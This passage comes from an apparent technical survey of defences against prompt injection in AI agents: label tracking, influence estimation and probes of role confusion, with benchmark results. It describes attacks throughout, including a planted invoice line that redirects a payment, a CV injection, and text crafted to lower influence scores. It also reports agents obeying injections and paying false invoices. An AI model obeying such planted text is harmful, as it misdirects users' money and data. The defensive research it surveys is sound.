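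To find $\omega$, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running the same program, which skips a computation and returns an empty value as soon as the computation's label becomes untrusted. This version never uses the invoice's contents, so it gives the same probabilities for both invoices. It also reaches every trusted result at least as often as the original does, as the inequalities require.

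The proof makes no assumption about how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model writes a program of the attacker's choosing and the assistant runs it. It does require correct labels on the data, and it simplifies by treating tools and data sources as parts of the program. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They also wrote the interpreter that runs the assistant in Lean, so the theorem applies to the software itself and not only to a description of it.

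The language also has a command for endorsement, and a second theorem shows that using it can't cause secrets to leak. But a program that uses it loses the trust guarantee for whatever the endorsed value affects. In the invoice example, the software blocks the payment if the program takes the account number from the file without endorsing it. Endorsing the number lets the payment through, but the guarantee then no longer protects the payee.

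### Task completion on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack. "One label" is the simple scheme that tracks a single label for the conversation. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models from 2024, so the comparison between columns matters more than the absolute figures.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, one label | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, one label | o1, FIDES |
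|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the simple scheme with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, which was better at working with variables it couldn't read. Travel is the exception because many of its tools are allowed to act on untrusted data anyway, so hiding the data brought little benefit and confused the planner.

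GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks without checks. Neither scheme allowed any when its checks were on, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly or that their policies didn't cover. FIDES allowed 21 with its checks off. In those runs, nothing stopped the planner from inspecting an untrusted variable and acting on what it found.

Two features of the experiment make the zero less impressive. The attack told the assistant to make a particular series of tool calls, and hiding text from the planner defeats that kind of instruction. An attack aimed at the reader's answers would have been a better test of the weaker payment rule. Costa and colleagues also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real application has to assign labels without knowing where the attacks will be.

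Garby and colleagues ran newer models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their assistant, RANDORI, writes its program and corrects it in a simulated world before it touches real data, so error messages from untrusted sources can't reach the planner. It may also endorse values, but it has to decide which ones while writing the program. They compared it with their own runs of CaMeL, with and without CaMeL's policies. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so those totals are smaller:

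| Assistant and model | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

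With only 16 banking tasks and three runs of each, differences of about ten points mean little, but the drop when CaMeL's policies are on is larger than that. Even without its policies, CaMeL resisted all but 5 of 622 attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that in two thirds of the pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible program for the task would contain, so separating the planner from the data defeats the attack before any label is checked. AgentDojo is therefore good evidence for the separation but a weak test of the labels.

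Both of RANDORI's failures were versions of the invoice example. Each time, the user asked it to read a file and pay as the file directed, but the attacker had replaced the contents with a false request for payment. RANDORI endorsed the contents and paid. When Garby and colleagues removed its ability to endorse, it resisted every attack, but with MiMo-v2.5 it completed only 54.2% of the tasks when there was no attack.

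### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

"Pay this bill" has a predictable plan, which is to read the file and send the money. In other tasks, the assistant learns what to do next only from what it reads. A shop's checkout page may tell it to log in first, and the login page may then send a one-time code by email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 such tasks, each with at least one helpful instruction in outside data. By the paper's count, only 6 tasks in AgentDojo require the assistant to change its plan along the way.

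In Li and colleagues' main comparison, CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models, which ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded either, but that isn't evidence of security when the assistant completes no tasks. Without any defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of the attacks on it succeeded. A version of Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign's training completed 55.0%, and 9.0% of the attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's result to its inability to revise its program after reading something new. That it scored zero with both weak and strong models supports this explanation.

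FIDES is more flexible, though Li and colleagues didn't test it. Costa and colleagues show how it could create a calendar entry for any meeting requested in a user's latest emails. The planner queries the reader about whether there is such a request and inspects only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details and passes them to the calendar in a variable. An attacker can influence the plan only through that one-bit answer. The same method would work for a login page if "log in" were on a list of permitted next steps, but someone would have to anticipate that step.

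When a narrow answer isn't enough, the assistant can ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with an assistant, PRUDENTIA, that can do this. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid inspecting data unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data before the planner inspects it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

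Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to systems with labels. An assistant without labels may complete more tasks, but developers often make it ask for permission before every consequential action. A fairer comparison would use the share of tasks each assistant completes without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, that share was 24.3% for an assistant without labels, 35.5% with one label for the conversation, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, when the assistants could ask, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8.

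This is a good argument against judging labels by task completion alone. But the experiment involved no real users and assumed that users would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive many requests start approving them without reading. Endorsing a whole document adds another risk, since a user who endorses the invoice because the supplier is familiar also endorses the line near the bottom. A request to approve one payment, with the account number displayed, would give the user a better chance of noticing an attack.

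### Policies and labels that someone has to write

According to Willison, the CaMeL paper acknowledges the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn's tasks because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies.

FIDES suggests that the burden can be smaller. Costa and colleagues wrote three general rules and assigned one to each of 27 tools. But a short rule can miss something important, and one of theirs ignores the labels on the payee and the amount. Stricter rules also reduce the number of tasks completed in systems other than CaMeL. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a 2026 system that checks a program's flows with Haskell's type system, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. They note that many of these tasks involve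 flows that no secure policy would allow.

Labels can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. In one banking task, the assistant must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In the FIDES experiment, each transaction's description was labelled untrusted, but its amount was labelled trusted. The planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, but whoever sends a payment chooses its amount as well as its description, so an outsider could have triggered the change by sending enough money.

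### Misleading text

All these designs control actions, but an attacker may only want to change what the user reads. Free text lacks the separate fields that let software check the labels in a tool call. If the user asks for a summary of some emails, an instruction in one of them can make the model reading them return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES doesn't prevent this. They excluded from their count an AgentDojo attack that gets the assistant to recommend a particular place to visit, because it neither changes the plan nor reveals a secret. They suggest displaying the untrusted label beside the text or withholding the text.

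Software can sometimes check text for secrets. FlowSeal, presented in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), labels private records by owner and examines everything an assistant tries to write or share. It kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. But it relies on a separate model call to judge whether a text reveals a protected record, and it isn't meant to stop prompt injection. The opposite problem is untrusted text that deceives its reader, and there is no list of protected records to compare that text with.

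Willison warned in 2023 that an attacker could use the assistant's reply to get the user to help with an attack. The reply might contain a block of encoded private data and a request to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. An attacker could do this more simply with the invoice: if the software blocks the payment, the assistant may still summarise the document, and the summary may include a polite note that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the user should make the transfer by hand.

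## The case for estimating which inputs influenced the output

Taint tracking on whole outputs labels an answer untrusted whenever the model has read an untrusted invoice, even if the answer uses nothing from it. Several research groups propose measuring which labelled inputs affected the answer and passing on only those labels. The network then doesn't have to carry labels, because the application already knows each input's source and only needs to find out which inputs mattered.

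If the software wrongly decides that an input didn't influence the output, an attacker's text can affect a payment under a trusted label. The proposals differ in how they measure influence and in how much harm a mistake can do.

### Leaving documents out

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have given the same answer without the less trusted documents. They start with a prompt $x$, a set of labelled documents $C$ and the model's answer $y$. For a more permissive label $L'$, they keep only the documents $C_{L'}$ whose labels are at least that permissive. The software may replace the full label with $L'$ if

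$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C_{L'}) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. PPL is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It equals 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises as the answer becomes less likely.

Testing every subset of the documents would take too long, so the algorithm tests one subset per label. It starts from the join of all the labels and moves towards more permissive ones as long as they pass.

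Suppose the user asks how much the company owes a supplier and which account to pay. The assistant retrieves a supplier list labelled trusted, a purchase order labelled internal and an invoice labelled external. The join of the three is external. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the answer has only two tokens, the account and the amount:

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of the account | Probability of the amount | Perplexity |
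|---|---|---|---|
| List, order and invoice | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| List and order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.34 |
| List only | 0.80 | 0.01 | 11.18 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the software can drop the external label, because perplexity rises by only 0.16 without the invoice, but it must keep the internal label, because the list doesn't contain the amount.

The software then runs the model again with only the list and the purchase order. It returns this second answer with the label "internal" and discards the first. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a heuristic that an attacker can mislead. But the estimate only helps decide when to delete the invoice. A mistake in it can't put the invoice's influence into the second answer, because the second run never receives the invoice.

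If the injected line had worked in the first run, the answer would contain the stranger's account. The model would be extremely unlikely to produce that account without the invoice, so the external label would stay and a policy could block the payment. The invoice still has some influence over whether its label is dropped. With only two labels, that influence amounts to one bit, so an attacker can affect whether the user gets a trusted answer but not what a trusted answer contains.

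The method helps only when the untrusted document is redundant. Without the purchase order, the amount would appear only in the invoice, and the software would have to keep the external label.

### How often the label can go

Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions. In the retrieval version, the documents are in the prompt, so each test requires another pass through the model. The nearest-neighbour version keeps them out of the prompt and mixes two distributions for the next token:

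$$p(y \mid x, C) = \gamma\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x, C) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

The first comes from looking up similar passages in the documents, and the second from the model alone. Removing a document changes only the lookup, which takes little compute, so the whole search adds only one model call. The baseline was introspection, which means asking the model which documents influenced its answer.

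One test had 64 questions about invented people's social security numbers and dates of birth. Each question came with 14 documents, each with a different label, so there were 16,384 possible combinations of labels. The retrieval version found exactly the right labels for 85.9% of the questions with both Llama 2 7B and 70B. The nearest-neighbour version did so for 53.1% with the 7B model and 57.8% with the 70B model, and introspection for 1.6% and 12.7%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and introspection improved with model size, so a current model would probably do much better at it.

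News articles were harder. The researchers paired reliable articles with unreliable ones on the same subject and wrote questions about them. The reliable article alone was enough to answer 647 of them. The 7B model dropped the unreliable label in 56.7% of these cases, but 22.7% of the labels it dropped belonged to articles that the answer needed. The 70B model's figures were lower, at 39.3% and 18.6%. Because of the second run, dropping a needed label makes the answer worse but not unsafe.

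In a third test, with assistants that search the web, email and calendars, the method assigned a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. The sample was small because only 20 of the 40 conversations had a label that could be improved. In most of the tests, the researchers scored the dataset's correct answer instead of the model's own, which made the right labels easier to find.

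### Geometric Information Flow

Deleting whole documents can't show which line of a long page affected a payment. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) scores individual tokens or passages without deleting anything. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, adds a small random vector $u$ to a passage's embeddings and considers how much the next token $Y$ reveals about $u$, which is the mutual information $I(u;Y)$. This is zero if $Y$ is independent of $u$.

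Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, so they derive a bound from the model's derivatives. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to the passage's embeddings. A small change $u$ moves that hidden state by about $Ju$, and the output matrix $W$ turns this into a change of $WJu$ in the scores of the possible next tokens. How far the probabilities then move depends on

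$$F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. Combining the steps gives a matrix $M = J^\top W^\top F W J$, and the distance between the old and new distributions, measured as KL divergence, is about $\tfrac12 u^\top M u$. If $u$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau$ in each direction, then

$$I(u;Y) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \log\det(I + \tau M) + o(\tau) \;\le\; \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,\text{tr}(M) + o(\tau),$$

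where the trace $\text{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first expression is an upper bound because the proof compares each noisy distribution with the model's original one. The exact formula compares it with the average of the noisy distributions, which gives a smaller or equal result.

Computing $M$ exactly takes thousands of backward passes through the model, one for each dimension of the hidden state, so the software estimates the trace from a few random vectors. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the estimate that took the least compute ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did, with a rank correlation of 0.957.

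Štorek and colleagues illustrate the score with a hiring assistant. A CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant obeys. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the injected instruction, 27 from the operator's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest.

Štorek and colleagues checked the mathematics in Lean. The proof assumes that near the given prompt, the Jacobian predicts the hidden state with an error that grows at most with the square of the change. It also assumes that the random estimate is accurate. They state that the proof doesn't verify any deployed model.

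They call the measure "locally sound". The term $o(\tau)$ stands for an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the noise disappears, so the bound describes vanishingly small changes to the embeddings and gives no error limit for changes of a realistic size. But an attacker who replaces one word with another moves the embedding a long way. Noninterference would require the output to stay the same for any two invoices, whereas a GIF score covers only tiny changes to the embeddings of the invoice the model has read.

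### A decisive yes or no

An input can decide the answer and still get an influence score near zero. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing data through programs that call language models, proves this with a model that has two possible outputs. Suppose the assistant has to say whether an invoice comes from an approved supplier, and the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by $20v$, where $v$ is a number that depends on the invoice.

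If $v = 1$, the probability of "no" is about two in a billion. Lowering $v$ to 0.9 raises it to about fifteen in a billion, so small changes in $v$ make practically no difference. The derivative of the log-probability of "yes" with respect to $v$ is $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$, and the trace in GIF's bound is $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Both measures are close to zero even though the invoice alone determined the answer. An invoice with $v = -1$ would make the model equally certain of "no".

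The cause is the matrix $F$. With two possible tokens, its effect is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when both tokens are equally likely and almost zero when one is nearly certain. Near-certainty is common in practice, and Xu and colleagues found that in one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, tokens other than the most likely one received less than 1% of the probability on average.

A perfect measure of mutual information would have a related problem, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, even if it authorises a large payment. A rule that ignores flows below a few bits would therefore ignore every yes-or-no answer.

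### GIF's detection figures

Štorek and colleagues tested how well the scores separate successful attacks from other runs. For each action, they measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring input tokens belonged to the injection, or to private data in the privacy tests. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation ranks above a randomly chosen harmless run, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over six models, GIF scored 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on a second injection benchmark and 0.75 on privacy leaks. RTBAS, an earlier system based on attention, scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57.

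These are good rankings, but the test used the benchmark's labels for malicious tokens, which a real application wouldn't have. Štorek and colleagues describe GIF's recall as near-perfect, but AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold an application would choose.

Xu and colleagues provide such figures for a different task, finding which inputs to a program's prompt reached the output. When they set GIF's threshold on Qwen3-8B to miss 5% of the inputs that reached the output, it also flagged 88.9% of the inputs that didn't. All its misses were among the most confident fifth of outputs, where it missed 27.4% of the inputs it should have flagged. GIF competes with their own method and wasn't designed for this task, but the mathematics does predict misses when the model is confident.

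GIF looks more useful for choosing which passages a second model should examine. Štorek and colleagues gave a language model the highest-scoring passages and asked it to allow or deny each action. On the two injection benchmarks, the small Qwen3-8B with three passages per action matched GPT-5.5 with the complete record, at less than an eightieth of the cost. But the second model makes the security decision, and it has to read the attacker's text to do so.

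### Reading without using

Attention is the only operation in an ordinary transformer that moves information between positions, so attention weights seem a natural measure of influence. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change at one position can affect another through an attention head only in proportion to the attention weight between them.

A large weight, however, doesn't show that the passage mattered. In an example that Xu and colleagues construct, one head gives passage A a weight of 0.6 and passage B a weight of 0.4. A second head attends only to A and writes the opposite of the first head's contribution from A. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are what the first head copies from the passages, the sum is

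$$0.6\,v_A + 0.4\,v_B - 0.6\,v_A = 0.4\,v_B.$$

Both heads attend more to A than to B, but only B affects the result. A tiny attention weight can be just as misleading, because a passage's words help determine how much attention it gets. In another construction, a head gives a passage a weight of two billionths, but different words in the same place would get nearly all the attention and change the answer.

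Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input. It is for programs that insert values, such as a search query or a retrieved document, into a prompt template. After a call, Sightline runs the recorded prompt and output through the model once. For each attention head, it records the average attention from the output to the input, the highest attention, and the input's share of the attention to the whole prompt. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so three numbers per head make 3,456 in total. A logistic regression turns them into a score.

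The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the error rate without assuming that the scores are accurate. Suppose the designer has 1,000 groups of related code repositories and accepts a miss rate of 1%. From each group, the software draws one input that reached the output, then sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. An input drawn the same way from a new group in the same population has at most a 10/1,001 chance, just under 1%, of scoring below the threshold.

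The tests covered four open models and code from 2,103 groups of repositories. Sightline missed about 1% of the inputs that reached the output. It correctly ruled out between 43.9% and 65.6% of those that didn't, compared with between 22.4% and 37.7% for the best alternative for each model. To check the tool without relying on human or machine judgement, Xu and colleagues also planted unique values in the inputs and kept the cases in which the output repeated them. Sightline flagged all 476. In the main tests, though, a language model generated the input values and three others labelled which inputs had reached the output.

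The practical gain is smaller than those percentages because only 12% to 14% of the inputs in these programs failed to reach the output. Clearing about half of them removes the label from roughly 5% to 9% of all inputs. Xu and colleagues also tried Sightline in an agent, where it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and an integrity policy still blocked every attack.

### Following influence through an agent's record

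An agent may save a note from a web page and use it days later, when the page is no longer in the prompt. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which uses the agent's log to trace information from its source to its later use. It builds a graph of tool calls and stores source labels alongside anything the agent writes to long-term memory, so a note still has its source label when the agent retrieves it in a later session.

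After the agent takes a consequential action, NeuroTaint checks every untrusted source that the graph connects to it. It looks first for a unique marker it attached to the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in parts of it. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action with a neutral sentence in place of the source. This last check is for cases such as an email that makes the agent forward later messages to a stranger, since those messages may contain none of the email's words.

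Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a consequential action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, which keeps labels outside the model, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms are expected, because FIDES follows labels without checking whether the content mattered. Its 92 misses are more surprising, because such a conservative method should miss few flows. Forty of them were in four frameworks where it flagged nothing, probably because it didn't recognise how those frameworks connect their tools. The flows in the benchmark are also the kinds that NeuroTaint was designed to find. On two existing benchmarks of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

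NeuroTaint's final check is weaker than the second run in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because it uses a model to predict what the agent would have done instead of running the agent. NeuroTaint still found 37 of the 40 flows that depended on this check. A larger limitation is that the audit happens after the run, when the assistant has already paid the invoice.

Since an influence isn't necessarily harmful, Cai and colleagues gave the flagged cases to a second model to judge. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, confirmed 89.5% of the benchmark's 200 real flows as unsafe and raised no false alarms.

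### Keeping the measured influence low

An attacker who knows how the software measures influence can write text that scores low. Against GIF, the attacker would try to make the model very sure of the stranger's account number, since the score falls as the model becomes more certain. The attacks in GIF's evaluation came from existing benchmarks, so nobody had written them to lower the score this way. Štorek and colleagues also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could compute the scores for much larger models with almost no loss of accuracy. This reduces the compute needed to run GIF, but it also lets an attacker test different wordings with little compute.

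Repetition defeats methods that remove one input at a time. If the stranger's account number is in both the invoice and an email, removing either one leaves the other, so neither seems to matter. In Xu and colleagues' tests, adding two copies of a value lowered the AUROC of removing one input at a time from at least 0.93 to between 0.54 and 0.69, while Sightline stayed at 0.99 or above. Siddiqui and colleagues' method also resists this attack if all the copies have the untrusted label, because it removes at once every document with that label.

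Sightline's limit on missed inputs assumes that new calls come from the same population as the calibration examples. Ordinary programs may satisfy this assumption, but text that someone has optimised to get a low score does not. NeuroTaint's model-based check has to read the untrusted source, so an attacker can address instructions to the check as well. Cai and colleagues exclude some disguises from their threat model, such as replacing letters with identical-looking characters from another alphabet.

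Deleting the cleared inputs and running the model again would protect against all of these attacks, whichever method produced the estimate. If an attacker got a malicious input cleared, the software would delete it before the second run. This requires another model call, and the new answer may be worse if the software deleted something needed for the task.

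## Whether the label lasts through the layers and into generated text

Unlike systems that estimate influence after the fact, designs that mark tokens or adjust attention scores work only if the label still has an effect many layers after the application attached it. Researchers disagree about how well labels last, partly because their experiments measure different things. A probe may read the invoice's label perfectly in layer 20 even if no later layer uses it. A model may also use the label while it reads the invoice but lose it when it writes a sentence about the invoice.

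### Reading the label layer by layer

Kariyappa and Suh suspected that a label added only at the input loses its effect with depth. Their indirect evidence was that models resisted attacks better when the label was renewed at every layer. *ASIDE* reports a more direct test on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained a separate linear probe at each layer to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts in which individual words didn't reveal the answer. They did this for the rotated model, one with segment vectors, one with delimiters and an explanatory prompt, and the original model before fine-tuning.

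With rotation, the probe classified every token correctly at the embedding layer and remained the most accurate of the four in later layers. With segment vectors, its accuracy also started at 100% but later fell to about the level of the delimiter model. The perfect initial scores mean little, because the application had just added the difference to the embeddings. The later decline would be expected if the offset, which is added only once, makes up a smaller share of the hidden state as that state grows.

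The other two models had no label on individual tokens, yet a probe could also distinguish instructions from data in them after several layers. These models must have inferred the roles from context, such as the markers, the layout and the meaning of the sentences. An attacker controls some of that context. A high probe score in layer 20 may therefore reflect the application's label, the model's inference from context or both, and when the two agree, the score doesn't show which.

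In an attack, a planted instruction is labelled as data but reads like an instruction. *ASIDE* tests this case with a classifier trained to recognise instructions from hidden states at layer 15. The researchers ran it on 1,000 SEP items with a test instruction in the data. In the delimiter model, the classifier identified 12% of all data tokens and 39% of the tokens in the planted instruction as instructions. With rotation, the figures were 5% and 15%.

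The rotated model's classifier was trained on rotated examples of non-instructions, so it could have learned to detect the rotation itself, which weakens this comparison. But if it had learned nothing else, it would have classified tokens in the planted instruction as instructions no more often than tokens in the surrounding data. It did so three times as often, so wording still affected the representation even though all of these tokens had the data label.

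### When the wording and the tag disagree

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied this conflict in ordinary chat models, whose only labels are the role tags around each part of the conversation. The tags mark five roles: the system prompt, the user, the reasoning that some models write before they answer, the answer, and tool output. They trained their probes on passages of web text, placing each passage inside all five tags in turn, so that the probes would not learn the style of each role.

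They then ran the probes on a short conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning tokens an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the answer's. This shows that the probes work on text very different from their training data. When the researchers removed all the tags, the average for the reasoning tokens was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85%, and the probe gave the same tokens only a 2% probability of being the user's.

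In a larger test with 200 conversations and four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues moved messages written by users from user tags to tool tags. This roughly matches the model's input when an injection in a tool result imitates the user. The average probability of the user role fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points and stayed between 76% and 88%. The probability of the tool role never reached 20%. The tags had some effect, but it was small compared with the effect of the wording from the early layers to the last.

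Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They conclude that role boundaries "exist at the interface but dissolve in latent space", meaning in the hidden states. The probes don't fully establish this. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state depend on the tag. User tags set them to (1, 0.5) and tool tags to (−1, −0.5). A probe trained on neutral text might add the first coordinate to half the second and classify a positive score as "user". Suppose also that wording typical of users adds 5 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second. Inside tool tags, text with this wording is at (4, −0.5) and scores 3.75, so the probe classifies it as the user's even though the second coordinate still distinguishes tool tags from user tags.

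The second coordinate is still −0.5. Another probe, trained on user-like text inside both kinds of tag, could easily read the tool tag from that coordinate. Role probes measure which role text most resembles along the directions that tags affect in neutral text. They can't rule out that the tag is still readable elsewhere, and results for the delimiter model in *ASIDE* suggest that it often is. Ye and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, describing tags and style as sharing overlapping projections rather than one identical feature.

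Security depends on which directions the model itself uses, and their evidence on this is stronger. They ran 1,000 trials in which an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a request to send away a private file. The request was always the same, but the text around it varied. They sorted the trials by how strongly the request registered as the user's before the model produced its first token. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The pattern also held among attacks of a similar type.

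This makes role confusion a very good predictor, but the trials don't quite prove it is the cause. Text that makes a request look like the user's may also make it more persuasive in some other way. A cleaner test would change the hidden states along the probe's direction while keeping the text fixed.

Earlier research had found that models follow a system prompt less reliably as it gets longer. Ye and colleagues found that the later a token came in the sequence, the less it registered as system text. Inserting more system tags along the way made no difference, which suggests that distance from the opening tag was not the cause. The models seem to have learned that system text comes first, and to rely on position more than on the tag. If so, repeating a delimiter every few hundred tokens in a long contract may not help much.

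### Two later checks

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* re-examined role probes along with four other ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state. It used one Qwen model and one Gemma model, with 2,000 attacks on each and 1,000 harmless prompts for comparison. The adapted probe measured how far external text registered as the system prompt. The following figures are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance, and PIShield is a probe that other researchers trained simply to detect whether a prompt contains an injection:

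| Probe and model | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it separated failed attacks from them, as role confusion predicts. However, the difference on Gemma is small, and 234 of the 569 successful Gemma attacks were strengthened versions that shared some added wording, which may have raised their scores. The study also adapts rather than replicates the work of Ye and colleagues, whose agent trials measured resemblance to the user instead of the system prompt.

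PIShield shows the opposite pattern, detecting failed attacks better than successful ones. This is probably because a blatant injection leaves a clear trace that also helps the model refuse it, whereas a successful attack may be subtler. A probe can therefore be excellent at detecting injections but poor at predicting which ones the model will obey.

Recognising an injection doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it either. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which an agent based on Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. An assistant paying an invoice, for example, might write that the last line looks suspicious and then make the payment anyway.

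The second check used a model with labels on every token. Shilov and colleagues used Ye and colleagues' recipe to train role probes on GPT-OSS-20B, with and without their own attention gates, and tested them on AgentDojo. Without the gates, the probes often failed to identify tool output as tool output. With the gates, they identified it far more reliably across the layers, and the representations of injected instructions looked less like user text.

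The gates add nothing to the hidden states and only change how much each token reads from each source, but this evidently leaves a trace that a probe can find. The gates also apply the label again at every layer, so it cannot fade.

The comparison favours the gated model in one respect. Its probes were trained to recognise tool text while the gates were already treating that text as untrusted, so the probes could learn from the gates' effect as well as from the tag. This is reasonable, since the gates are also on when the model is in use, but it means the result mostly concerns how readable the label is. Shilov and colleagues present the link between better role perception and robustness as a correlation.

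### Changing the label and watching the output

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a label is to change only the label. *ASIDE* did this by swapping embeddings on 1,000 SEP items. The model obeyed a planted instruction almost twice as often when the instruction's tokens had instruction embeddings instead of rotated ones.

So the rotated model does use its label, which no probe could have shown. But the label only partly determines whether the model obeys, and the rest depends on wording and position. If the label fully determined it, the model would obey nearly every instruction with instruction vectors and nearly none with data vectors. Since the swap didn't quite double compliance, the model was still more than half as likely to obey with data vectors as with instruction vectors.

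Zhang and colleagues intervened in a different way when they removed the attention penalties from their finished Provenance-Aware Transformer and kept the ring vectors. On the three test sets unlike the training data, attack success rose from at most 0.05% to between 12% and 98%. The held-out items that resembled the training data allow a fuller comparison:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, no rings | Rings | Rings, penalties removed |
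|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 40.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that suppressing injections requires an explicit gate in the attention computation and that the vectors can't do it alone. The first claim is plainly right for their finished models, but the second doesn't follow, as the results in the table suggest. Llama-3-8B obeyed 0.8% of the injections after fine-tuning on the same data with no ring components. With the penalties removed, their model obeyed 72.0%, more than twice as many as the original model. If removing the penalties had only taken away one of several defences, the model should have resisted injections at least as well as the one with fine-tuning alone.

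The explanation probably lies in how the models learned. Let $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ be what position $i$ receives from attention, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. Training adjusts a model by following derivatives, and the ones that matter here are

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial v_j} = \alpha_{ij} I \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i),$$

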